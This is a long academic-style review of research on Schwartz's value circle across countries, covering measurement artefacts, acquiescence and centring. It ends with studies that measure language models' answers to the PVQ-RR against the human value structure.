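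The calculation ignores differences within classes, which can also be large. An empty class doesn't mean that nobody in the country values both equality and independence. The program assigns people to the class that best matches their answers, so someone who leans slightly towards growth may end up in the weak social class.

Latent class analysis always produces classes, so it matters whether the same ones appear in other rounds of data. Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, checked the five classes against the 2010 and 2012 rounds, with 155,467 respondents from 32 countries across the three rounds. The classes reappeared with broadly similar but not identical profiles. The proportion of each country's respondents in each class was also stable, as was the link between the growth class and development.

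Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt found that the share of people in each class stayed stable, as they had expected, even though these years included a severe economic crisis. If people's values depended on their current income, the growth class should have shrunk in the countries that suffered most. The stability suggests that any effect of wealth on value structure works slowly, perhaps through the conditions in which people grow up.

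### Correlations from 376 samples

Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz extended the comparison far beyond Europe, analysing 376 samples from 104 countries, with 466,047 respondents in all. National samples came from six rounds of the European Social Survey and two waves of the World Values Survey, which has surveyed people's values in nearly a hundred countries since 1981. Another 54 samples of teachers and 66 of university students had answered the SVS.

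The World Values Survey adds many countries, but it uses only ten portraits adapted from the PVQ, one for each basic value, so a misunderstood sentence can distort a whole value. Self-transcendence, for example, is measured by one portrait for universalism and one for benevolence. The researchers treat these results with caution and look only for general trends.

For each sample, the researchers calculated a centred score for each of the four higher-order values and then the six correlations between them. They pooled the correlations with a meta-analysis that lets the true correlation vary between samples and accounts for small samples being less precise. A country's population doesn't affect how much influence its samples have. Because 152 of the 376 samples come from the European Social Survey, Europe has much more weight than its share of the world's population.

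Two of the six correlations are between opposites and four are between neighbours. All four pairs of neighbours should correlate about equally if the map is as tall as it is wide, but if it is flattened, the social and person pairs should correlate more highly than the growth and protection pairs.

| Higher-order values | All samples | SVS, students | SVS, teachers | European Social Survey, 2012 | World Values Survey, wave 6 |
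| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social side: self-transcendence and conservation | .08 | −.02 | −.07 | .17 | .09 |
| Person side: openness to change and self-enhancement | .09 | .16 | .10 | .08 | .02 |
| Growth end: self-transcendence and openness to change | −.41 | −.40 | −.36 | −.42 | −.44 |
| Protection end: conservation and self-enhancement | −.41 | −.33 | −.33 | −.44 | −.46 |
| Opposites: openness to change and conservation | −.73 | −.69 | −.67 | −.77 | −.69 |
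| Opposites: self-transcendence and self-enhancement | −.56 | −.67 | −.60 | −.57 | −.45 |

The correlations between opposite values were negative in all 376 samples, but only because the scores were centred. Almost all correlations between uncentred scores were positive, even those between opposites. The order of the correlations was similar either way, so the conclusion that opposites are the least compatible values still holds.

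Self-transcendence and openness to change are neighbours on the circle, but they correlated negatively in almost every sample. So did conservation and self-enhancement, which are also neighbours. Correlations between the neighbours on the social side (self-transcendence and conservation) and the person side (openness to change and self-enhancement) were close to zero on average but varied widely. Those on the social side ranged from −.45 to .55 across samples. In the 2012 European data, the social pair correlated positively in 20 of the 29 countries and the person pair in 14.

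These figures contradict the 1995 claim that the circle's two main dimensions are orthogonal. Rudnev and colleagues, including Schwartz, write that openness versus conservation and self-transcendence versus self-enhancement "are not independent in most countries", especially in less developed ones.

### How flat is the average circle?

The same correlations give a rough estimate of how long each axis is. In Strack and Dobewall's formula, a correlation is the sum of a general term, a term for the social–person axis and a term for the growth–protection axis. If the four higher-order values are at the corners of the square, the products of their positions are all +½ or −½, and most of the formula cancels out. This leaves two subtractions:

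social–person variance = average of the social and person pairs − average of the opposites

growth–protection variance = average of the growth and protection pairs − average of the opposites

For all samples together, the social–person figure is .085 + .645 = .73, and the growth–protection figure is −.41 + .645 = .235. The growth–protection variance is therefore about a third of the social–person variance, which makes the average map a little over half as tall as it is wide. The general term drops out. If centring lowers all six correlations by about the same amount, most of its effect drops out too.

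The same calculation for each survey gives a growth–protection variance of 45% of the social–person variance among teachers, 42% among students, 30% in the 2012 European data and 19% in the last wave of the World Values Survey. The European figure is surprising because the general population of these mostly rich countries has a flatter circle than teachers and students from all over the world. If national wealth were all that mattered, the European circle should be less flat than theirs.

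The type of sample may be the reason, since teachers and students have more schooling than the general public. But they also answered the SVS, while the public answered portraits. The World Values Survey's low figure is also hard to interpret, because the survey covers more poor countries than the European one and measures each value with only one portrait. Students and teachers therefore seem to give too favourable a picture of the circle, but it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the questionnaire.

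### What income explains

Rudnev and colleagues then tested whether the correlations depend on a country's wealth, measured as the logarithm of gross national income per head, adjusted for prices. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from $5,000 to $10,000 is the same size as one from $20,000 to $40,000. In two further models they added average years of schooling and the Gini index, a measure of income inequality.

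| Pair | Income alone | Income, with schooling held constant | Schooling, with income held constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social side | −.09 | −.12 | +.04 |
| Person side | −.01 (not significant) | −.06 | +.06 |
| Growth end | +.09 | +.11 | −.03 |
| Protection end | +.05 | +.08 | −.04 |
| Openness to change and conservation | −.01 | .00 (not significant) | −.02 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | −.02 | −.01 (not significant) | −.02 |

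The coefficients look small apparently because they are changes in the correlation itself for each standard deviation of log income. If they were standardised in the more usual way, they would have to be around .6 for income to explain as much as it does. On this reading, the pair at the growth end correlates at about −.50 in a country one standard deviation poorer than average and −.32 in one equally far above average. The social pair falls from .17 to −.01, so neighbouring values become more independent of each other as income rises.

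By the same two subtractions, the growth–protection variance is about 20% of the social–person variance in the poorer country and 46% in the richer one. The circle is still flattened in the richer country, but much less so.

The researchers had also expected opposing values to become more independent in richer countries, but they did not. This may be because, in the formula, the correlation between opposites depends on the sum of the two axes' variances, so it hardly changes if one axis gets longer while the other gets shorter.

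Income alone explained up to 40% of the differences between samples in these correlations, compared with at most 13% for schooling and less than 9% for inequality. The 40% is for the pair that income predicts best. That is a substantial share for a single economic indicator across three questionnaires, but it is less than the 58% implied by Strack and Dobewall's correlation of .76 in Europe. Poorer countries in Europe are also mostly the formerly communist ones, which may have made development look more important than it is.

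The link with income largely held when Rudnev and colleagues analysed each survey separately, so it doesn't depend on mixing students with national samples or on one set of questions.

This also matters for researchers who use values to explain attitudes. An earlier study by Eldad Davidov and others found that self-transcendence predicts favourable attitudes to immigrants more strongly in richer countries. Rudnev and colleagues suggest this is because people in poorer countries who score high on self-transcendence tend to score low on openness, and low openness may make people warier of immigrants. The two effects partly cancel out unless the analysis includes openness, which the earlier study left out. The weaker link in poorer countries would then not show that people there apply their concern for others less widely.

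### More schooling, less differentiation

Among countries with the same income, those with more years of schooling have a less differentiated value structure, in which the social–person contrast dominates more. The researchers had not predicted this. All four schooling coefficients for neighbouring values have the opposite sign to those for income.

This is some evidence against the view that the circle fits badly in poor countries because people there have had too little schooling to answer well. If that were the main problem, more schooling should make the structure look more like the circle. But the schooling variable is a national average, and 120 of the 376 samples consisted entirely of teachers or university students. For them, it reflects the society around them rather than their own education.

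In the two subtractions, one standard deviation more schooling goes with an increase of about .07 in the social–person variance and a decrease of about .015 in the growth–protection variance. So schooling mainly goes with a sharper division between social and personal values, and there is hardly any sign that it weakens the conflict between growth and protection. Higher income goes with an increase of about .10 on the growth–protection axis and a decrease of about .085 on the social–person axis.

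Rudnev and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that schools teach people to sort values this way, through lessons in moral reasoning, role models and the unwritten rules of school life. For example, a child learns early that sharing and obeying the teacher are both good behaviour, and that showing off and breaking rules are both bad. This is plausible, but years of schooling is a crude measure of what children learn about values because it doesn't capture what schools teach or how well.

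The other interpretation is confounding, because richer countries also have more schooling. Income and schooling correlated at .26 to .63, depending on the year. Even a correlation of .63 widens the standard errors by less than a third, so it doesn't make the estimates very unreliable. A bigger danger is that countries with a lot of schooling for their income differ in some other way from countries with little.

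A communist past could explain the apparent effect of schooling. Communist governments expanded schooling in countries that remained fairly poor, while Portugal and Spain became much richer even though many of their adults had left school early. Among countries with similar incomes, those with more schooling will therefore often be formerly communist. If communism or its collapse flattened the circle, a model that leaves communism out would show this as an effect of schooling. Hungary, Slovakia and Ukraine have well-schooled adults and a weak growth–protection axis, which fits this explanation well but would also fit a real effect of schooling.

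A better test would compare people with more and less schooling in the same country. The national figures can't replace it because, even if well-schooled countries have flatter circles, the best-educated people within each country may still have the roundest ones.

### Needs, survival and variety

Rudnev and colleagues explain the effect of income with Abraham Maslow's theory of needs. Maslow thought that people turn to needs such as self-actualisation once they have enough food and safety. In a poor country, most people must concentrate on survival, which goes with protection values. In a richer country, more goals are achievable, so some people still stress security or status while others turn to independence or the welfare of mankind. People's values then vary in more ways, and the structure becomes more complex.

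This differs from Fontaine and colleagues' explanation that people in less developed economies seldom have to choose between growth and security. Here people may face that choice, but almost everyone makes it the same way. The five classes are consistent with this idea, as is Strack and Dobewall's finding that people differ least on the growth–protection axis in countries where the average person puts protection first.

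The evidence on inequality fits this explanation less well. Of two countries with the same average income, the more unequal one will usually have more people who struggle to meet their basic needs, so its circle should be flatter. But the Gini index made almost no difference to the correlations between neighbouring values. Data on inequality were missing for 165 samples, many of them perhaps from poor countries, so the result counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it.

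The link with national income also appeared in samples of students and teachers, though few university students are short of food, even in poor countries. This is another problem for Maslow's theory, which is about a person's own needs. The theory can explain the link in these samples only with an added assumption, such as Inglehart's idea that insecurity in childhood has lasting effects. That would also explain why the growth class did not shrink during the economic crisis.

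By the same explanation, if variety is low where nearly everyone is insecure, it should eventually fall again where nearly everyone is secure and has turned to growth. Rudnev and colleagues don't discuss this implication. They modeled each correlation as changing in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so their models would not detect such a turning point.

### Europe and Asia after 2018

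The countries where the circle is flattest may differ from the rest in more than income. In *Human Values and Modernization*, Korotayev, Zinkina and Meshcherina (2019) combined data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study to compare countries' average values. Across Europe and the countries that Europeans settled in the Americas and Oceania, nations that value openness to change more tend to value self-enhancement less (*r* = −.35). Across Asia and Africa, the correlation is positive and strong (*r* = .65).

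These are correlations between national averages, so they don't show how people within a country organise their values. Averages can rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to conflicts between values within individuals. For example, younger people tend to rate both openness and self-enhancement higher, which could raise both averages in a country with a young population. Korotayev and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that age explains little of the contrast.

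The researchers propose two explanations. Asian and African countries may be at an earlier stage of modernisation, in which people first become more ambitious and only later more concerned with others. Or modernisation may take different paths in different civilisations. Japan and Taiwan support the first explanation, because they are rich and have low self-enhancement, like Western Europe. The researchers nevertheless think the second explains more. If they are right, a country in Asia or Africa could become as rich as Austria without its people's values becoming like Austria's. But a study of averages can't show whether the growth–protection axis would stay short there.

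## Whether the misfit comes from the questionnaire, 2008 to 2026

A short growth–protection axis needs an explanation based on poverty or culture only if it reflects people's values. It could instead come from the questionnaires. An item may mean something different in a poor country, people there may be more inclined to rate every item alike, or the researchers' corrections may distort the correlations.

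The circle could flatten if a portrait, such as the one of someone who cares for nature, means something different to some people. Strack and Dobewall report that Fischer and colleagues suggested in 2011 that people with few resources judge growth values by their use in daily life, so protecting nature becomes a matter of personal health. A farmer who says he resembles the person in the portrait may be thinking of clean water for his children. His answer is then about security, but the researcher counts it as universalism.

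A small change of this kind can hide a conflict between two values. Suppose universalism and security each have a variance of 1 and correlate at −.30 in both a rich and a poor country, but in the poor country each person's universalism score equals their actual universalism plus 0.3 times their security. The covariance between this score and security is −.30 + .30 = 0, so the data show no conflict, even though it is as strong among respondents there as in the rich country.

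### Measurement and structural invariance

Researchers look for such changes with a model in which each answer depends on the value behind it:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer the model predicts for someone who scores zero on the value. Measurement invariance has three levels, each stricter than the one before.

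| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | which items measure which value | only the general pattern |
| Metric | also the loadings | how values relate to each other and to other variables |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | countries' average scores |

If people in the farmer's country read the nature portrait as he does, it would measure security as well as universalism there, which would violate even configural invariance.

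Structural invariance, which Fontaine and colleagues called structural equivalence, is a separate condition because it concerns how the values relate to each other, not how the items measure them. If a country's circle is flat even though the questionnaire has metric invariance, the cause is probably people's values. Without metric invariance, the cause could be the values or the items.

The shape of the circle doesn't depend on scalar invariance, because adding a constant to everyone's answers in a country leaves the correlations within that country unchanged. Scalar invariance does matter for the link Strack and Dobewall found between a country's average position on the growth–protection axis and the variance within that country, because that link involves comparing averages across countries.

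### Twenty countries in one model

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested all three levels in *Bringing Values Back In*, using data from 39,596 people in the first round of the European Social Survey. They first ran a separate factor analysis in each of 20 countries. The items measured their values acceptably, but the analysis could not separate all ten values in any country. After they merged values that were too highly correlated, each country had between five and eight left. Of the 61 pairs they merged, 59 were neighbours on the circle.

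Davidov and colleagues merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence to fit a joint model of all 20 countries, leaving seven values. Each merger combines values within the same higher-order value, so the circle's broader structure is preserved. Multidimensional scaling of the same data had separated all ten values in 15 countries. They think factor analysis separates fewer values because it is based on what items have in common, while scaling picks up their differences.

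They then required more and more to be equal across countries. The table gives two measures of fit, the CFI and the NFI. A perfect fit scores 1 on both, and researchers usually want at least .90.

| What the model holds equal in all 20 countries | CFI | NFI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which items measure which value | .91 | .90 |
| Loadings | .91 | .89 |
| Loadings and the relations among values | .88 | .86 |
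| Loadings and intercepts | .82 | .80 |

Requiring equal loadings across countries hardly worsened the fit, so Davidov and colleagues accepted metric invariance, although the model with varying loadings did better on two other criteria. Requiring equal intercepts worsened the fit a great deal. The results therefore don't support comparing average values across all 20 countries, though they do support it for some smaller groups. For example, researchers can compare Denmark and Spain if they allow the intercepts of five items to differ.

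The third row bears most directly on the circle. With equal loadings, the relations among the seven values still differed between countries, as one would expect if the values themselves were organised differently. This counts against the artefact explanation, but not strongly, because the loss of fit is modest and the model compared covariances, which also depend on how much people in a country vary on each value.

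The choice of countries is a bigger limitation. Of the five countries where Strack and Dobewall later found a growth–protection variance below 5%, only Hungary took part in the first round. The items may well mean the same thing in Denmark and Portugal but something else in Turkey or Ukraine. Davidov and colleagues warn against generalising to other countries and describe metric invariance as a necessary condition for equal meaning. They suggest adding cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood each item. These would quickly show, for example, whether a farmer reads "nature" as clean water.

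### Portraits that fit the neighbouring value better

Factor analysis may have merged the neighbouring values because Schwartz chose the wrong items. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, argue that he picked items to cover the whole breadth of each value and paid too little attention to whether they go together. In the 40-item PVQ, for instance, the power items describe a man who wants to be rich, one who wants to tell others what to do and one who likes to be the leader. Wealth can be a source of power, but a person can also want it as an achievement.

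A factor analysis estimates the correlation between two values after allowing for measurement error. With two items per value, this is roughly the average correlation between items of different values, divided by the square root of the product of the two correlations within values. Suppose the two power items correlate at only .20, the two achievement items at .40, and power items with achievement items at .30. The estimate is

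.30 / √(.20 × .40) = 1.06,

which is impossible for a correlation, so the researcher has to merge the two values. If the power items correlated at .50 instead, the estimate would be .67, and power and achievement could remain separate.

Strack and Dobewall's positions for the 21 European portraits fit this criticism well. On their map of 33 countries, the portrait of someone who wants to be rich is within 6 degrees of both achievement portraits, but 44 degrees from the other power portrait, which is about getting respect and obedience. The nature portrait is also apart from the other universalism portraits. It lies 24 degrees from the social end of the social–person axis, compared with 38 for equality and 50 for tolerance, so it expresses growth less clearly than they do.

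Knoppen and Saris tested the 40-item PVQ on two samples of German students, of 395 and 321 people. In the first sample, the model with ten values had a CFI of only .83, and their software flagged 78 places where the model probably misdescribed the data. They propose 15 narrower values instead. Achievement, for example, splits into achieving goals and achieving recognition, and tolerance drops out of universalism, leaving social equality and the preservation of nature.

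Their criticism explains why the ten values are hard to separate, but not why the circle is flatter in poorer countries. Their evidence comes from students in Germany, where the circle fits well, so badly matched items can't be enough to flatten it. Broad values could still contribute indirectly, because people in different countries can more easily respond to different parts of a value that combines nature, equality and tolerance.

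### Acquiescence and the missing variance

Acquiescence is a better candidate because it varies with development. In Strack and Dobewall's 98 samples, the variance due to acquiescence correlated at −.71 with the variance on the growth–protection axis, or −.69 within survey rounds. Samples in which people rated most items alike tended to show less variance on this axis. Acquiescence also tended to be higher in less developed countries, correlating at −.66 with development within rounds.

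Acquiescence can shorten an axis because the variance of each portrait adds up to 100%. If people's general level of rating accounts for more of it, less remains for their values. Acquiescence accounted for 12% of the variance in Belgium, the lowest share, and 32% in Turkey, the highest, leaving 88% and 68% for everything else. If acquiescence simply adds to answers that would otherwise have been the same, a growth–protection share of 22% at Belgium's level of acquiescence should fall to about 17% at Turkey's (22 × 68/88), but the actual figure for Turkey was 2%.

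Acquiescence could distort the results more if it replaced people's real answers, since someone who ticks the same box throughout reveals nothing about their values. But about nine in ten people would have to answer this way to reduce 22% to 2%, and the social–person axis would shrink in the same proportion. Across the 98 samples, acquiescence was almost unrelated to the length of that axis (the absolute correlation was below .10).

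Combining the two within-round correlations for acquiescence (−.69 and −.66) with the .76 between development and growth–protection variance gives the correlation to expect among countries with equal acquiescence:

(.761 − .657 × .694) / √((1 − .657²)(1 − .694²)) = .56.

Acquiescence explains part of the link with development, but a substantial correlation remains after controlling for it. Controlling for it may even remove too much of that link, since Strack and Dobewall suggest that telling positive values apart could itself be a sign of development.

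The way people answered may also matter. Davidov and colleagues report that 86% of respondents in 2002 completed the values questions in front of an interviewer, but almost everyone in Finland and Sweden, and half the Norwegians, returned them by post. People may give more approving or more uniform answers with an interviewer present, which would make the Nordic circle look better than others. This can't explain why Austria, where people did not generally answer by post, had the longest growth–protection axis of all.

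A ceiling effect is harder to dismiss. The PVQ offers six boxes, and if most people in a country tick the top one for security, researchers can't tell who among them cares about it most. Differences between people would then seem to disappear in the countries where the average person values protection most. Strack and Dobewall acknowledge that ceiling effects often create links between averages and variances. A longer answer scale, or questions that make people choose between growth and protection, would test this explanation.

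### How centring lowers every correlation

The size of the negative correlation that centring creates depends on the number of scores. Suppose a person has *k* scores, and each score has variance *v* and the same covariance *c* with every other score. After centring, the scores sum to zero for everyone, so the variance of their sum is zero too:

*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c* = 0

Dividing by *k* and rearranging gives the correlation:

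*c*/*v* = −1/(*k* − 1)

If scores are independent and vary equally, centring them makes each pair negatively correlated. The correlation is stronger when there are fewer scores, at −.33 for four and −.11 for ten.

If the scores are related, their correlations can differ, but as long as they vary equally the average is still −1/(*k* − 1). For the four higher-order values, the average of the six pooled correlations that Rudnev and colleagues report is

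(.08 + .09 − .41 − .41 − .73 − .56) / 6 = −.32.

This is almost exactly what centring alone would produce. The match didn't have to be so close, because they centred on each person's average across all items, not on the average of the four scores. Therefore, only the differences between the correlations, not their overall level, are evidence of how much people's values conflict.

This weakens Rudnev and colleagues' conclusion that self-transcendence and openness to change are incongruent. They base it on the correlation of −.41 between the two, which is only .08 below the baseline, whereas the correlation between openness to change and conservation is .40 below it. People who care about equality may therefore not be unusually hostile to independence. The conclusion that the circle is flattened still holds, because it depends only on differences between the correlations.

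When Rudnev and colleagues left the scores uncentred, nearly all the correlations became positive but kept a similar order, and the correlations between neighbouring values were still linked to income. Acquiescence raises all uncentred correlations and tends to be stronger in poorer countries, so by itself it should make all four neighbouring correlations fall as income rises. Those at the growth and protection ends rise instead. Centring and acquiescence distort correlations in opposite directions, so finding the link with income both with and without centring is the best evidence that neither creates it.

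### Three questionnaires and one bias

Rudnev and colleagues also argue against the artefact explanation on more general grounds, because they found the same pattern with the SVS, the PVQ-21 and the ten portraits in the World Values Survey. They consider it "highly implausible" that one measurement bias would recur in all three and in different kinds of samples, and conclude that the differences between countries are structural.

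Their reply is a good argument against blaming particular items. If the nature portrait misleads people in poor countries, that shouldn't affect the SVS in the same way, since the SVS lists "protecting the environment" alongside more than 50 other items. A mistranslation could explain the misfit only if it recurred in separate questionnaires and dozens of languages.

It does less to rule out the effect of habits that people bring to any questionnaire. The three questionnaires are far from independent, because all of them ask for ratings and the World Values Survey took its portraits from the PVQ-21. If people in poorer countries were more inclined to give answers that others approve of, they would rate equality, obedience and safety highly together, and wealth and excitement low together. Self-transcendence would then move closer to conservation on every questionnaire, as it does in poorer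 countries. A longer list of items wouldn't help detect this, but comparing anonymous answers with answers given to an interviewer might.

Rudnev and colleagues also cite a study that found partial metric invariance for self-transcendence and self-enhancement in the first round of the European Social Survey, but they only assume that this extends to the other two higher-order values and to later rounds. They mention a 2012 study by Davidov and others that linked how universalism items work to a country's economic development. So at least one growth value seems to behave differently in poorer countries, and measurement and structure may both contribute to the misfit.

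### Nineteen values and a looser test

The refined theory of 2012 divides the circle into 19 values. It splits six of the original ten values. Universalism, for example, becomes concern for all people, concern for nature, and tolerance, while power becomes dominance over people and control of resources. It also adds humility, between self-transcendence and conservation, and face (protecting one's public image), between conservation and self-enhancement.

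Several of these divisions resemble those of Knoppen and Saris, who had also separated nature from equality, freedom of thought from freedom of action, and humility from tradition. The new questionnaire also dealt with some older complaints. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) describes how each portrait is now a single sentence about what is important to the person, and three portraits measure each value. With the earlier two-sentence portraits, a respondent might resemble the person in one sentence but not the other.

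Cieciuch and colleagues analysed answers from about 3,000 people in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. In an earlier exact test of the same data, all 19 values had shown metric invariance, but only ten had shown scalar invariance. An exact test requires loadings and intercepts to be identical in every country, a standard most questionnaires don't meet.

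They then tried an approximate test, which assumes that differences between countries average zero and are usually small. The researcher decides how small by setting their variance. A variance of 0.01, for example, means that about 95% of the differences lie within 0.2 of zero. All 19 values passed this test at the scalar level.

A looser test is easier to pass, and Cieciuch and colleagues say that researchers need more simulations to decide how much difference to allow. The result is useful for comparing average values among these eight countries. It is of little use for explaining the flattened circle, because the countries are mostly rich and the shape of the circle doesn't depend on intercepts.

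### The revised questionnaire in 49 groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the revised questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, who answered in 32 languages between 2017 and 2020. For the ten basic values, the average Cronbach's alpha was .76, compared with .57 for the European Social Survey's portraits and .61 for the SVS. Of the 19 narrower values, 15 had an alpha above .60 in at least 41 groups. Humility reached that level in only four groups, and personal security in 16.

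These figures may be too favourable in poorer countries because acquiescence also raises alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*,

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Three items with nothing in common except acquiescence at Turkey's 2008 level would correlate at .32 and have an alpha of .59, almost enough to pass. Twelve such items, the number that measure openness to change in the PVQ-RR, would reach .85. Schwartz and Cieciuch calculated alpha from uncentred answers, so their results, including the finding that all four higher-order values were reliable in every group, don't show how much of the consistency comes from the values.

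Schwartz and Cieciuch tested metric invariance separately for the items of each higher-order value. It held across all 49 groups for self-transcendence, openness to change and conservation. It did not hold for self-enhancement, and came close only after they made two adjustments to the model. They interpret the results as showing "virtually the same meaning of values" everywhere, with some caution about self-enhancement.

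Analysing the higher-order values separately misses the shift in meaning that could flatten the circle. If people in Ghana associate nature with security, a model that contains only self-transcendence items can't detect it, because the security items are in another model and the nature items could still correlate with each other. The 2008 model was better for this purpose because it analysed all the values at once.

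The self-enhancement results give some support to the view that the misfit comes from the questionnaire. The fit was worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs, and across the groups the comparative fit index (CFI) correlated at .55 with the Human Development Index. So measurement quality varies with development, at least for self-enhancement, one of the two self-protection corners of the circle. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people facing scarcity have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest.

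### How well the 49 circles match

When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the 49 groups with equal weight, all 19 values appeared in the predicted order. They then rotated each group's map to match the pooled one and compared the values' positions along each axis using Tucker's phi, a measure of similarity. A phi above .90 counts as a match, and a phi below .85 as a clear mismatch.

Every group matched on the social–person axis. According to the article's text, 40 groups also matched on the growth–protection axis, but its summary table lists only eight exceptions: Costa Rica, Ecuador, Ghana, Indonesia, Israeli Arabs, the Philippines, South Korea and Turkey. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines were clear mismatches. Phi on this axis correlated at .48 with the Human Development Index, so a much better questionnaire did not remove the link between fit and development.

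But phi doesn't measure the length of an axis. If *x* is an item's position on the pooled map and *y* is its position on a group's map, then

phi = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² Σ*y*²).

If every *y* is one tenth of *x*, the factor of one tenth cancels and phi is exactly 1, so a perfectly regular but very flat ellipse would count as a perfect match.

Phi does respond to flattening indirectly, because random errors matter more on a short axis. If chance displaces items by about a third of their typical distance from the centre along the axis, phi is about .95. If the axis is half as long and the errors stay the same size, phi falls to .83, a clear mismatch. A low phi can therefore mean a short axis, noisy answers or misplaced items. The correlation of .48 shows that the growth–protection axis is less regular in less developed countries, but it isn't comparable with Strack and Dobewall's .76, which is about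 the axis's length.

Schwartz and Cieciuch think the poorer match on this axis may come partly from the problems with self-enhancement. That is possible, but self-enhancement also lies on the person side of the circle, so measuring it badly should disturb the social–person axis too. Perhaps that axis is long enough that the errors don't disturb it much.

### Who the 53,472 people were

Researchers in each country recruited samples for their own studies, on paper or online. Most were convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to reach. The article gives ages but not occupations or education, so it is impossible to count the students or online volunteers exactly. In 19 of the 49 groups the average age was under 25. In ten of these, most people were within about three years of the average, which suggests that they were mainly students.

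Six of these ten groups are among the eight exceptions on the growth–protection axis: Costa Rica, Ghana, Indonesia, Israeli Arabs, South Korea and Turkey. The other four, from Colombia, Georgia, Peru and Vietnam, matched. Of the remaining 39 groups, only Ecuador and the Philippines are exceptions. Many of the ten come from countries that are less developed than most of Europe, so the correlation with the Human Development Index may partly reflect who took part.

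People of the same age and occupation probably resemble each other more than people in a whole population do, which makes correlations smaller and maps noisier. This explains South Korea's result better than poverty does, since South Korea is a rich country. But it doesn't easily explain Ecuador and the Philippines, two of the three clear mismatches, where the average ages were 42 and 32. It also doesn't explain why all ten young groups matched on the social–person axis.

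Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine all matched the circle, although their growth–protection axes had been very short in the European Social Survey. The matching samples had fewer than 250 people each, with average ages of 24 or 25. The PVQ-RR, a better questionnaire, may have picked up a second axis that the PVQ-21 missed, young volunteers may organise their values differently from their parents, or phi may not have detected a short but regular axis. Giving the PVQ-RR to a national sample in one of these countries and estimating the variance on each axis would help to decide between these explanations.

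The countries range more widely than in the European Social Survey and include India, Vietnam, Ghana and the Philippines, but the very poorest are still missing. Ethiopia, Nepal and Bangladesh, for example, are not included. Sub-Saharan Africa contributed 400 people in Ghana and 490 in South Africa, and both groups answered in English. The Ghanaians were 23 years old on average, with little spread in age. They can't represent farmers or market traders, and if English was a second language for many of them, that could explain some of their misfit. The Indian sample answered in Hindi and matched, but its average age was 27 and its schooling is not reported.

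Newer work has mostly added to the evidence on reliability. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review from 2026, found 34 articles that used Schwartz's questionnaires. The PVQ performed best, with high internal consistency in samples from South Africa, Austria and China. This is encouraging for the portrait format, but acquiescence raises internal consistency, so the result doesn't show that people in these countries distinguish growth from protection.

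Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60, eight times as many as in the Chinese sample of 2021. They report that it measures the 19 values and the four higher-order values consistently. A sample this large could be used to compare people with more and less schooling, or richer and poorer regions, within one country and with one questionnaire. If the growth–protection axis were shorter among poorer people even at equal levels of acquiescence, differences between national translations could not explain it.

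## Language models measured against the circle, 2023 to 2026

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, so it can answer a values questionnaire. Researchers apply Schwartz's theory to these models by giving them one of his questionnaires, labeling text with his values, or instructing them to answer as someone who holds a particular value. Most of these studies measure value priorities, such as whether a model rates benevolence above power. A few also test whether a model reproduces the circle, but those results are harder to interpret because the circle describes correlations across people, and a model is not a sample of people.

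### Three hundred runs of one questionnaire

Several early studies treated a model as a single respondent, but in 2023 Grgur Kovač and others found that the values ChatGPT expressed changed considerably with the context. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied the context and treated the answers as if they came from a population.

The researchers gave the PVQ-RR, with its 57 portraits for 19 values, to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Newer models have since replaced all six. Each model received the whole questionnaire at once and rated every portrait from 1 to 6. It did this 300 times with each of five prompts, at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 a model gives almost the same answer every time.

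The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four told the model whom to answer as:

- someone with a given title and surname
- someone of a given age and gender, with a given occupation and hobby
- a character the model had just invented in two or three sentences
- "a person that is" followed by a value, for instance "obeying all rules and laws"

Rozen and colleagues call the last of these a value anchor.

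Their human benchmark was a single map of the 19 values, based on Schwartz and Cieciuch's data on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Many of these people were young volunteers. They rotated each model's map to match the human one and added up the remaining squared distances between the two maps. The averages below cover all models and both temperatures.

| What the prompt specifies | Lowest misfit | Average misfit | Highest misfit |
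| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (basic prompt) | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Title and surname | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| An invented character | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| A value anchor | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

If these figures are on the usual scale from 0 to 1, 19 points scattered at random would have a misfit of about 0.92 on average. GPT-4 had the same misfit with the basic prompt at temperature 0, so its map matched the circle no better than random points would. Value anchors gave the best match, or tied for it, in all but one comparison.

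The models reproduced people's value priorities much more easily than the structure of the circle. Prompted with names at temperature 0, Gemini Pro ranked the 19 values in nearly the human order (a correlation of .84), but its map had a misfit of 0.71. With the same settings, GPT-4 gave the same average score to all six values that people rank highest. It probably chose the top rating nearly every time, which would leave almost no variation for calculating correlations.

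### A structure needs a population

Correlations between values can only be calculated across respondents who differ, so one person's answers to the PVQ-RR give a value profile but not a value structure. The same is true of one run of a model, and repeating the run may not help. Gemma 2 27B, given the basic prompt at temperature 0, scored some values identically every time, so Rozen and colleagues could not calculate correlations for those values. Researchers therefore have to introduce variation between runs themselves, and the structure they find depends on the kind of variation they introduce.

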